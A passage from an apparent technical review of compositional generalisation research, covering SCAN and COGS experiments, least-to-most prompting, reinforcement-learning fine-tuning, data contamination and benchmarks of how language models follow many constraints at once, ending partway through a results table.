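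For the learner to succeed, every module must appear in the training tasks, and every group of modules must sometimes appear together with modules outside the group. Breaking either condition lowered performance. Using a few modules much more often than the rest did no harm, but making a few modules rare did, which is consistent with the failure on skewed verbs.

By this standard the add-jump split is impossible to pass, because "jump" appears in training only on its own. Yet networks trained with enough other verbs pass it. The difference seems to be that these modules are unrelated grids of numbers, so knowing fifteen of them doesn't help predict how the sixteenth combines. Redhardt and colleagues show that different task families can then produce exactly the same training data. SCAN's verbs, however, differ only in the action they name, so examples of other verbs can stand in for the missing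 examples of "jump". Training coverage can therefore come from examples of the item itself or of many similar items. Coverage here means how much of the space of words, phrase types and combinations the data sample.

### More images of the same kind

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the amount of training data from its variety. The word "scaling" in the title of Redhardt and colleagues' paper could blur this distinction by suggesting that any additional data will help. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. The training images contained only some of the possible pairings, and the test used the others.

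When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one pairing, training on up to four times as many images made little difference. Accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen pairings than on familiar ones. If every red object is a square and every square is red, adding more such images cannot show whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape.

A better test is the setting in which each value appeared in two of its three pairings, because the properties can then be told apart in the images. Networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairings, but their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits still fell by about 78% when the digits came in unseen pairings with colours. In every dataset, however, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by only 3% to 17%.

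Accuracy on unseen pairings rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values, even with the same number of images, and when they included more of the pairings in training. But it passed 90% on most datasets only once training included more than three quarters of all pairings. These scores are also inflated, because the researchers used the test images to choose the best point in training.

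Real image collections fall far short of that coverage. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a widely used training set of captioned images, and found that most pairs, such as "melted apple", occur rarely or never. A larger collection of the same kind would mostly add examples of common pairs.

### New structures as well as new words

So far the missing item has been a word or a property. The structural cases in COGS looked harder, and Kim and Linzen's networks had scored almost zero on them. Moisio and colleagues argue that the same lack of variety explains these scores. COGS has between 20 and about 400 words of each kind it tests, but only three ways of building a noun phrase.

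They call the missing property type diversity. The type diversity of noun phrases is the number of different rules that build them. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one rule and count once, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Each verb in SCAN likewise counts as a separate rule for making a verb, so Patel and colleagues had increased type diversity when they added verbs.

Moisio and colleagues studied the COGS case in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. They gradually added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never the tested combination. Each row of the table includes the additions above it, and the scores are averages over 12 runs.

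| Addition to the training data | Example | Accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| none | "Mary saw a cat on a mat." | 1.7% ± 1.7 |
| phrases with "-ing" verbs in subjects | "A dog eating a bone saw …" | 6.2% ± 4.3 |
| the same phrases in objects | "… saw a cat chasing a mouse." | 16.8% ± 8.5 |
| adjectives | "A big dog …" | 26.0% ± 13.7 |
| relative clauses | "… a small mouse that walked." | 55.4% ± 18.2 |
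| plurals | "Big dogs …" | 69.3% ± 12.7 |
| more verb tenses | "… that will walk." | 73.3% ± 10.2 |
| two invented kinds of noun phrase | "Big dogs a1 a bone …" | 92.4% ± 1.9 |

Because the additions also made the dataset larger, Moisio and colleagues tested the effect of size by enlarging the starting dataset by 60% with sentences that used familiar patterns and different words. Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%, so size alone did not help. Adding new tenses, which introduce no new kind of noun phrase, changed accuracy by an amount well within the variation between runs.

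The third row is more surprising, because changing the *objects* in training improved accuracy on *subjects*. According to Moisio and colleagues, the network has to learn that all these phrases belong to one type. If "-ing" phrases occur only in subjects and "on a mat" only in objects, the training data gives little evidence that the two are interchangeable. When "-ing" phrases occur in both, this is easier to learn.

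To compare words and structures directly, Moisio and colleagues built 120 versions of the SCAN training set, all but one of roughly equal size, and trained 14 Transformers on each. Every version included only one simple example of each of three test items: the verb "jump", the "opposite" construction, and an invented command to carry out three phrases in a different order. The versions varied in how many similar items they contained, with up to 90 additional verbs, 90 additional constructions like "opposite" and 16 additional reordering commands. As these numbers increased, accuracy on all three test items rose from 0–3% to 60–90%. When the number of different similar items was about equal, the two structures were no harder than the verb.

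That comparison is not quite as general as it sounds, because each new structure in these SCAN versions has its own marker word, such as "opposite", so learning it is a lot like learning a new word. Modified subjects in COGS have no such marker, and the additions from ordinary English raised accuracy on them only to about 73%. On SLOG, the successor to COGS, greater variety and some changes of notation raised average accuracy across the cases tested from 27.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Moisio and colleagues do not claim that enough variety would bring Transformers to a human level, and they warn that most of their results varied greatly between runs.

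When the amount of data is fixed, adding one kind of variety can also reduce the benefit of another. With ten extra verbs, adding 90 constructions raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, adding the constructions lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

Keysers and colleagues reported that accuracy on CFQ fell as compound divergence rose. In Moisio and colleagues' versions of SCAN, accuracy instead rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. The test commands stayed the same, but each construction added to the training set made it less like them and so increased the divergence. High divergence can therefore mean either that the test is harder or that the training set contains more constructions.

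Moisio and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty, but it doesn't overturn the results on CFQ. Keysers and colleagues kept the mix of individual rules almost constant between training and test, while here that mix diverged too. Compound divergence may still rank splits by difficulty when the mix of rules stays almost constant.

### Looking for failures inside the network

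Training data are hard to inspect at the scale of a large language model and don't fully determine what a network learns, so several researchers have looked for signs of compositional generalisation in the network's internal states. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to identify which modules a task used from the network's hidden layers. Networks whose modules could be decoded more accurately also performed better on unseen tasks. This held even when the input explicitly listed the modules, because the networks that failed had lost that information by the later layers.

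The same relationship appeared, more weakly, in four image generators. Redhardt and colleagues gave them prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Across kinds of prompt, the decoder's accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success.

Uselis and colleagues found a related pattern in their image networks. Those that generalised well represented an image roughly as the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. If the sum is exact, the vector for a red circle follows from three others:

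red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square.

Uselis and colleagues prove that two pairings per value are enough to classify every unseen pairing if a model represents each input as an exact sum of vectors, one for each property value, and those vectors are sufficiently independent. Their own networks needed far more pairings to develop such representations. CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained vision models, represented inputs this way only in part. For each dataset, the best model recognised at least one property with over 90% accuracy from two pairings per value, but no model did so for every property.

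Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which particular combinations a network would get wrong. They start from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must point in similar directions. When a command uses two such concepts together, they may interfere, and the network may lose track of one. For a combination of *m* concepts with directions **a**₁ to **a**ₘ, Lu and colleagues define compositional interference as

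CI = (1/*m*) × maxᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(**a**ᵢ, **a**ⱼ)|.

In words, add up each concept's similarity to all the others, take the largest total and divide by the number of concepts. (A concept may also need several directions, in which case *m* counts the directions.)

Suppose that in some network the cosine between "jump" and "around" is 0.6, between "jump" and "left" 0.1, and between "around" and "left" 0.3. Adding each word's cosines with the other two gives 0.7 for "jump", 0.9 for "around" and 0.4 for "left". The interference for "jump around left" is the largest total divided by the number of words, or 0.9 / 3 = 0.30. If "walk" has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of the other two words, the largest total for "walk around left" is 0.4 and its interference is about 0.13. We can therefore predict, without running either command, that the network will have more trouble with "jump around left" than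 with "walk around left".

This is mostly compatible with the finding that models do better on "jump" when its representation is close to those of other verbs, because those verbs are mostly alternatives to "jump", while the measure compares concepts that occur together. The two ideas do conflict for a command like "jump and walk", which contains two verbs.

Lu and colleagues first tested the measure on small Transformers trained on random samples of 4% to 80% of SCAN's commands. They ranked the unseen commands from most to least interference and checked whether failures clustered near the top. To score a ranking, they averaged the share of failures among the top-ranked commands as more commands were included, so a random ranking scores about the same as the overall failure rate. One network failed on 29.7% of commands, and its ranking scored 45.9%. The ranking beat chance in all 11 settings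 with enough failures for a reliable test. But the correlation between interference and correct answers was modest, ranging from −0.04 to −0.28. The test also used random samples, which are the easy kind of SCAN split.

To check whether the ranking only reflected which words are rare in training, Lu and colleagues compared it with word frequency and with how often words occur together. Interference correlated more strongly with correctness in 11 of 13 settings. They also trained 75 networks on identical data from different random starts, and tried to predict each network's failures with the rankings from all 75. Ordered from worst predictor to best, a network's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. So each network had some weaknesses that the shared training data did not determine, but its own ranking predicted its failures only slightly better than the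 other networks' rankings did.

The language-model experiments used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, and used the model's internal states on those separate steps to compute interference. The table compares the resulting ranking with a random ranking.

| Model | Random ranking (failure rate) | Ranking by interference |
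|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.3% | 69.9% |

They also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, by comparing its representation of the fact in English with directions typical of that language. For Llama-3.2-3B, ranking facts by this comparison predicted failures better than the baseline, the overall failure rate, in all ten languages. For two other models it did so in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't need to combine the fact with the language.

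Such a ranking helps someone choosing what to test find failures sooner, but many combinations with low interference fail too. For OLMo and Qwen, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the first tenth of the list, where the worst failures should have been. The method also needs access to a model's internal states, which users of closed models don't have. It still involved some testing on combinations, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the combined examples to choose which layer to measure. The results also depend on how the states are prepared. Without a step that subtracts the average state for each kind of prompt, the score for Llama on two-step questions fell to 77.8%, slightly worse than chance.

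All of this evidence is correlational, but An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to change a network's internal structure. Their measure, homomorphism error, is the average error of a small function trained to predict the network's internal state for "jump twice" from its states for "jump" and "twice". In small Transformers trained on a SCAN-like language, inserting meaningless words into the training commands raised this error and lowered accuracy on longer commands from about 47% to 42%. The error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Penalising it during training produced a small but statistically significant improvement in accuracy (*p* = 0.023).

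What the penalty changed is less clear. An and Du define the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states at its two words. A function that receives both states could learn to compute that average even if the network had not combined the words' meanings.

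## Large language models on SCAN, 2022–2026

In nearly all the SCAN experiments so far, researchers trained a network on hundreds or thousands of SCAN commands before testing it. A large language model can attempt the task without this training, through in-context learning. A researcher writes a few commands and their answers into the prompt, followed by a new command, and the model continues the text while its weights stay fixed. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network also worked from examples in its input, but they had first trained it on many similar problems. A language model has had no such deliberate training, only training on whatever text its developers collected.

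With SCAN's original splits, researchers knew which combinations were missing from training. A large language model's training data are vast and usually secret, so nobody can be sure that "jump twice" is new to it, and researchers control only the prompt. *COGITAO* (2025), a visual test in which models apply transformations singly and in combination, was designed to measure generalisation relative to a known training set. Since that is impossible with frontier models, *COGITAO* gave them five examples in the prompt and, in one condition, tested them on a combination that was not among the five. A prompt can also include explanations of the rules, unlike SCAN's training sets.

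In-context learning and compositional generalisation may be connected. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that a Transformer trained to learn from examples in its input, with no pretraining on ordinary text, did significantly better on compositional tests than models not trained to do so. Training on more of these problems improved its results further.

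### Examples from the other side of a split

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, measured how much it matters whether the examples in a prompt resemble the new command. They used a SCAN split made by Keysers and colleagues' method, in which the two sides contain very different combinations of the same rules. In the familiar condition, the examples and the new command came from the same side. In the unfamiliar condition, they came from opposite sides. If ID is the average accuracy in the familiar condition and OOD the average in the unfamiliar one, then

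relative gap = (ID − OOD) / ID.

A model that scored 40% with familiar examples and 30% with unfamiliar ones would have a gap of 25%.

The researchers picked examples that covered as many of the words and actions in the new command and its answer as possible. On SCAN, five examples covered all of them, so a missing word can't explain the failures at that point. Someone using a model in practice could not choose examples this way, because it requires already knowing the answer.

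Only Codex, OpenAI's family of models trained on computer code, scored above 1% on SCAN in either condition. The other three families tested, OPT, BLOOM and CodeGen, had up to 6.7 billion parameters. Given ten examples from the other side of the split, the larger Codex model averaged 16% and the smaller one 2%, yet their relative gaps were similar. The gap means little by itself, because a model that gets 2% right in both conditions has no gap.

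Larger models had smaller gaps on GeoQuery's database questions. Adding examples also narrowed Codex's gap on GeoQuery and CFQ, but going from one example to ten widened it on SCAN. Perhaps extra examples from the same side of the split as the new command were more likely to include one almost like it. Hosseini and colleagues could not tell whether Codex did better because it was trained on code or because its two models were the largest they tested.

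### Least-to-most prompting

In the same year, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google Research got nearly every command in the length split right by changing the prompt. In their method, described in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the model first breaks a command into simpler ones, then solves these in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

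The paper compared least-to-most prompting with two simpler methods. The plain prompt contained 14 commands with their answers. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 commands but explained how to get each answer, so that the model would also write out its steps. Least-to-most prompting used those 14 explained examples and added eight that showed how to break a command down. The table gives accuracy on the length split for three OpenAI models of the time.

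| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

The 14 answers are each at most eight actions long, while training answers in the original length split go up to 22, so the task was harder than the original split in that respect.

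One of the published successes is "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right". In SCAN's notation, with × for repetition, it went like this:

1. The model received the eight decomposition examples and the command. It listed four simpler commands: "jump left", "jump around left", "jump around left thrice" and "walk opposite right".
2. It then received the 14 explained examples and "jump left", and answered LTURN + JUMP.
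3. With that answer in the prompt, it gave (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 for "jump around left".
4. For "jump around left thrice", it gave (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 × 3.
5. For "walk opposite right", it gave RTURN × 2 + WALK.
6. For the whole command, it joined the last two results: (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 × 3 + RTURN × 2 + WALK.
7. An ordinary computer script expanded this expression into 27 actions.

In step 3, the model wrote that it was repeating "jump around left" four times, when it should have written "jump left". The researchers' example for "walk around left" contained the same mistake. The model copied the faulty wording and still got the right answer, so its written explanation is not a reliable record of how it got there.

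Code-davinci-002 failed on only 13 of the 3,920 test commands, and Zhou and colleagues examined each failure. In all 13, the model broke the command down correctly. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". For example, for "run around right thrice" it repeated the turn and run nine times instead of twelve, although it had just correctly expanded "run around right" into four repetitions. These six errors look more like slips in multiplication than a failure to learn the rule. In the other seven, it solved both halves of the command but joined them in the wrong order, treating "after" as "and".

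Good results evidently required both a good prompt and a model capable of following it, as the weaker models made a wider range of mistakes. Of 20 failures by code-davinci-001, seven involved a faulty decomposition. In one, the model went directly from "run left" to "run around left twice", skipping "run around left", and repeated the turn and run twice instead of eight times. Text-davinci-002 once invented an action, LOOK_LEFT.

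### What people had already worked out

The obvious objection is that the researchers did the hard part here by dividing up eight commands and writing the rules out in words, whereas a network trained on SCAN has to learn on its own that commands have parts.

The division matters a lot on the length split, where Chen and colleagues had seen networks attach "thrice" to the wrong words. One of the eight decomposition examples, "look around right thrice and walk", shows "thrice" applying to "look around right" as a unit, which removes the ambiguity that had caused many networks to fail. That command needs 25 actions, so it is itself a length-split test command, although the prompt doesn't include its answer.

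Another complaint is that the 14 explained examples cover all of SCAN's meaning, as Zhou and colleagues intended. This is less damaging for the length split, because compositional generalisation assumes that a learner has met every part and rule. The model still had to apply "thrice" to phrases with "around", which none of the 14 answers illustrates. The complaint is more serious for the add-jump split, because the examples include "jump left" and "jump right thrice", two commands which that split withholds from training. Zhou and colleagues report the same success rate on all of SCAN's splits, but their add-jump score is no evidence that the model could use "jump" after seeing it only by itself.

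The script is a smaller problem. With it, the model didn't have to write out up to 48 actions, which removed much of the risk of miscounting or stopping early. But the plain and chain-of-thought prompts used the same compact notation and scored about 16%, so the script can't explain the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues taught the language model to expand the expressions itself, it was right 99.7% of the time. If errors in the two steps were independent, the combined accuracy would still be about 99.4%.

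How well least-to-most prompting works on other tasks depends on how easily the problems can be broken into subproblems. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), eight decomposition examples are enough for SCAN because its grammar is small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 60.9%. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the decomposition, the model could solve almost all the problems it had previously got wrong. They concede that SCAN commands are relatively easy to decompose and that a prompt written for one kind of problem usually fails on another.

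A model can divide a task correctly and still make more errors as the number of steps grows. In another of their tests, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. It divided the lists without error, but its accuracy fell from 94.0% with four words to 74.0% with twelve. Four words need three joins and twelve need eleven, so if errors were independent and equally likely at each join, accuracy with twelve words would have been about 80% (0.94 to the power 11/3). Most of the errors were dropped or added letters.

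The 99.7% result is good evidence that a 2022 language model could apply known rules to thousands of new combinations when given a method, but poor evidence that it could find the method itself. The model got about one command in six right when given only the examples, or the examples with explanations.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pretrained model can also be fine-tuned, or trained further, on SCAN. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining significantly improved fine-tuned models' results on SCAN and COGS, even when the pretraining text was entirely non-English or was computer code. Familiarity with English verbs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit, although non-English text and code often contain some English words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse.

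Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to test whether rewarding complete answers works better than supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the correct answer up to some point and learns to predict what comes next. It can become very good at this without learning to keep a whole answer consistent.

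They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each training command, the model generates eight answers, each of which receives a reward *r*. If μ is the average reward of the eight and σ their standard deviation, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too abruptly. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight are correct. Then μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and give no basis for favouring any of them. Fu and Liu found training unstable when they started with reinforcement learning, so they gave the models some supervised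 training first.

Fu and Liu also tried a composite reward that gives credit for partly correct answers. One part is the share of required actions that appear anywhere in the answer. The other is the share of positions at which the answer follows the right pattern, whatever the actions are. The correct answer to "jump twice and turn left" is JUMP JUMP LTURN, whose pattern is two identical actions followed by a different one. WALK WALK LTURN has the right pattern at every position but contains only one of the two required actions, LTURN. With their weights of 0.2 for the pattern and 0.1 for the actions, it earns 0.25 out of a possible 0.3.

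The scores below are exact-match averages over three runs.

| Training | Length, Llama | Length, Qwen | Turn-left, Llama | Turn-left, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11.9% | 18.4% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 18.5% | 22.7% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| GRPO, composite reward | 23.4% | 21.8% | 70.7% | 78.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but the scores are surprisingly low for models of this size. Lake and Baroni's two-layer LSTM averaged 90.0% on the turn-left split. On the length split, a network could score 19.8% by solving only the commands made of phrases from its training data, and the best of these models scored only slightly higher.

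Fu and Liu also gave Llama ten attempts at each length-split command and counted the command as solved if any answer was correct. By that standard, supervised training scored 23.8% and the composite reward 24.4%, compared with 11.0% and 23.9% on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. With either training method, the model failed all ten attempts on about three quarters of the commands.

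The wrong answers were often close. Llama trained with the composite reward matched the correct pattern at 92.4% of positions on average, and since correct answers match everywhere, the wrong ones must have matched at about 90%. The typical error therefore can't have been doing "jump around left" twice instead of three times, because omitting those eight actions would lose at least a sixth of the positions even in the longest SCAN answer. But both this measure and the composite reward ignore anything after the point where the correct answer ends, so many wrong answers may have been right up to there and then continued with extra actions.

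### Why training on SCAN can do worse than a prompt

A model with 16,990 training commands scores 23%, while another with 22 examples in its prompt scores 99.7%. The models differ, but they also received different information. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) also traces the length split's difficulty to the phrases with "around" and "thrice" that are missing from training. More training on the other commands can't supply these phrases. Reinforcement learning can't either, because the model earns rewards only on training commands, so its rewards never depend on how it handles "jump around left thrice". The least-to-most prompt directly demonstrates how to divide such phrases.

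Fine-tuning may also weaken an ability the model already had, as further training on the original SCAN commands did in Patel and colleagues' experiment. Fu and Liu found signs of a similar narrowing on CFQ and GeoQuery, where supervised models' wrong answers contained more of the three-symbol sequences that were common in training. They did not run this analysis on SCAN, so it is a guess that the same narrowing happens there.

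Prompting is not better than fine-tuning in general. When prompted with plain examples, code-davinci-002 scored 16.7%, below the best fine-tuned models. On CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, Llama averaged 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning, while the networks of 2019 had scored under 20%.

### Contamination and invented words

All these results rest on the assumption that the models had not already learned SCAN from their pretraining data. The dataset has been public since 2017, and anyone can download it from the *scan-tasks* page on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. The platform also hosts SCAN commands and answers written as instruction prompts, the kind of material developers use to train models to follow instructions. Models could therefore have trained on SCAN, but there seems to be no published measurement of whether any particular model did.

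The low score with plain examples is some evidence that code-davinci-002 had not simply memorised the answers, since a model that had should have needed less help. It isn't conclusive, because the prompts asked for answers in a different notation from the dataset's, and a model might recall the answers only in their original form. Models trained since 2022 could have an additional advantage, because research papers explain SCAN's rules in full and Zhou and colleagues published their prompts. The training data may therefore include instructions for decomposing the commands used in the test.

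Replacing the words with meaningless ones removes part of the problem. Sun and colleagues did this when they trained T5 and BART on meaningless strings. Researchers can also do it in a prompt, using invented instructions like those that Lake, Linzen and Baroni gave to people. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) describes one such test, in which the model translates invented words such as "lug" into colour names. The model gets five examples that together contain every word, then must translate new combinations and state what each word means. Researchers can compare its stated rules with the real grammar to distinguish a failure to find a rule from a failure to apply one.

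*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) used Lake, Linzen and Baroni's original task. Language models proposed rules, checked them against the examples and revised them. Generating five candidate sets of rules per round instead of one made the results worse. The researchers suggest that picking the candidate that best fitted the examples favoured rules that failed on new instructions. They also warn that a handful of examples can have several interpretations, so a model may give a reasonable answer that the marking scheme counts as wrong.

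Invented words protect against memorised words and answers, but the grammar behind this task has been public since 2019, so a model might still recognise the puzzle from its form. A safer test would generate a new grammar along with the new words, as Lake and Baroni did for their meta-learning network.

### Newer models

The latest SCAN scores for prompted models appear to come from *Route-and-Reason* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to cut costs by sending easy steps to small models. As a baseline, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, got 68% of 200 SCAN commands right when asked to break each command into steps and solve them in order. When it generated two answers for each step and kept the one it rated higher, its score fell to 52%. Llama 3-8B scored 17% and 13% with the same two methods.

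GPT-4o did worse than code-davinci-002 had two years before GPT-4o's release, even though GPT-4o's test commands were not restricted to the difficult length split. The most likely reason is the prompt, since Zhou and colleagues had designed theirs closely around SCAN's grammar. A prompted model's SCAN score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

There appear to be no published SCAN scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. There also seem to be no tests of how these models combine instructions that use invented words. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave invented Italian words to two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but only asked them to choose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one, which involves no combining. The scores from 2022 and from GPT-4o don't show how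 current frontier models would do. Current models might well solve the length split from a plain prompt, but because the dataset is so old, it would be hard to know whether they had worked out the rules or seen them in their training data.

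## From recombined words to combined constraints, 2023–2026

The newest models may have no SCAN scores, but researchers have extensively tested fairly recent ones on the more practical task of following several requirements in one instruction. A user might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs and never uses the letter "e". Each checkable requirement is called a constraint.

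In SCAN, a network has to work out which words in a command belong together. Most instruction-following tests instead list constraints that must all be met, such as writing an essay that has three paragraphs and avoids the letter "e". A model needs no grammar to see that both constraints apply, and the difficulty lies in writing a text that meets them. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model would parse "jump around left thrice" correctly. SCAN requires an exact match, but many different essays would be acceptable, so a program or a second language model checks each constraint separately.

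What counts as new is also less clear, because the models' undisclosed training data surely include many requests with word limits and bullet points. A test may be new because it uses rare types of constraint, combines familiar types in unfamiliar ways, or has more constraints than usual. The SCAN results give good reason to distinguish these cases, since networks that could handle a new verb often failed on longer answers.

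### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A short program can check each constraint, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgement. But the types are few and public, which makes them easy to train for, and no prompt has more than three constraints.

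*FollowBench* (2023) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, from one up to five, so researchers can see where a model begins to fail. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format and examples, and GPT-4 judges whether the model has met the open-ended ones.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which adds constraints to 300 user prompts. The constraints are of 58 types that IFEval lacks, and these drew partly on suggestions from language model users. One type requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Because each prompt has at most two constraints, low scores must come from the type of constraint rather than the number.

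In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran three models on all three tests and counted a response as correct only if it met every constraint.

| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 86.0% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.1% | 83.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.3% | 78.5% | 36.1% |

These appear to be the latest side-by-side scores for the three tests. All three models date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

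Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low IFBench scores to overfitting: developers have trained their models so heavily on IFEval's constraints that the skill doesn't carry over to others. At least one developer has described making training data from IFEval's list. But Pyatkin and colleagues also chose their constraints to be hard, so some of the gap must come from difficulty. One of their training experiments helps a little to separate the two explanations. They trained a model on 29 other types of constraint and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. Including all 25 gave the highest IFEval score, but the number included had much less effect on the IFBench score, so training on IFEval's constraints seems to help mainly with IFEval.

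An experiment by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, is more like SCAN because only the arrangement of the parts changes. They took 192 sets of four ordinary words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and asked 36 models to write a sentence using the words in a specified order. They tested all 24 possible orders of each set. "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" is correct only for the order listed above.

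The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, used 98.9% of the words but had all four in the right order in only 74.4% of its sentences. That figure fell to 19.0% when the prompt did not mention order, so the instruction clearly affected its output. Mistral Large scored about 24% whether or not the prompt mentioned order. Many models also wrote the same sentence for several different orders of the same words, which suggests they defaulted to one arrangement. Some orders are awkward in English, and Sakai and colleagues rely on linguistic theory for their claim that people can compose a sentence for any of them.

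### Multiplying pass rates

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints that a model satisfies. For someone who needs the whole instruction followed, the joint pass rate matters more. It is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint given. If the failures are independent of one another, the joint pass rate is a product,

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of satisfying constraint *i*. A model that satisfies each of ten constraints 95% of the time will satisfy all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). To reach 99% on all ten, it needs about 99.9% on each (0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.999). Individual failures would have to become fifty times rarer, from one in twenty to one in a thousand.

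If failures are not independent, a model that fails each of ten constraints 5% of the time could pass all ten in anywhere from 50% to 95% of responses. The rate is 95% if all ten failures always occur in the same responses, and 50% if no two ever occur in the same response.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports low joint rates on 75 prompts modelled on professional work, such as scheduling and business writing, with about 21 criteria each. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, GPT-5.5 on 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 34.9%. With so few prompts, the order of these three models means little. If the criteria were equally hard and failures independent, a joint rate of 40.4% would correspond to meeting each criterion about 96% of the time, so a model can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail most of the prompts.

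### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures how both rates change as constraints accumulate. The test uses 36 types of constraint, each with its own checking program. They include exact numbers of paragraphs or sentences, forbidden letters, sentences in alphabetical order, tables, sums and small logic puzzles. A generator picks between one and twelve of these at random and attaches them to a topic. It discards impossible combinations, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone". The ranges for details like word counts stay the same however many constraints a prompt has, so that prompts with more constraints don't also have harder ones.

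Fifteen models answered about 4,500 prompts each, which gave 369,753 individual checks. Averaged over the models, the per-constraint pass rate with *k* constraints closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1).

Each added constraint therefore cut the rate at which models met every constraint to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of their responses. With twelve, they met all of them in 1.4%.

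The product rule with a fixed *p* would miss part of this decline, because a model also becomes less reliable on each constraint as *k* grows. The table gives per-constraint rates for six of the models, and the number of constraints at which the joint rate first fell below 50%. The last column concerns a formatting instruction that came with every prompt.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint rate under 50% at | Used answer tags |
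|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 | 90% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 | 90% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 | 73% |
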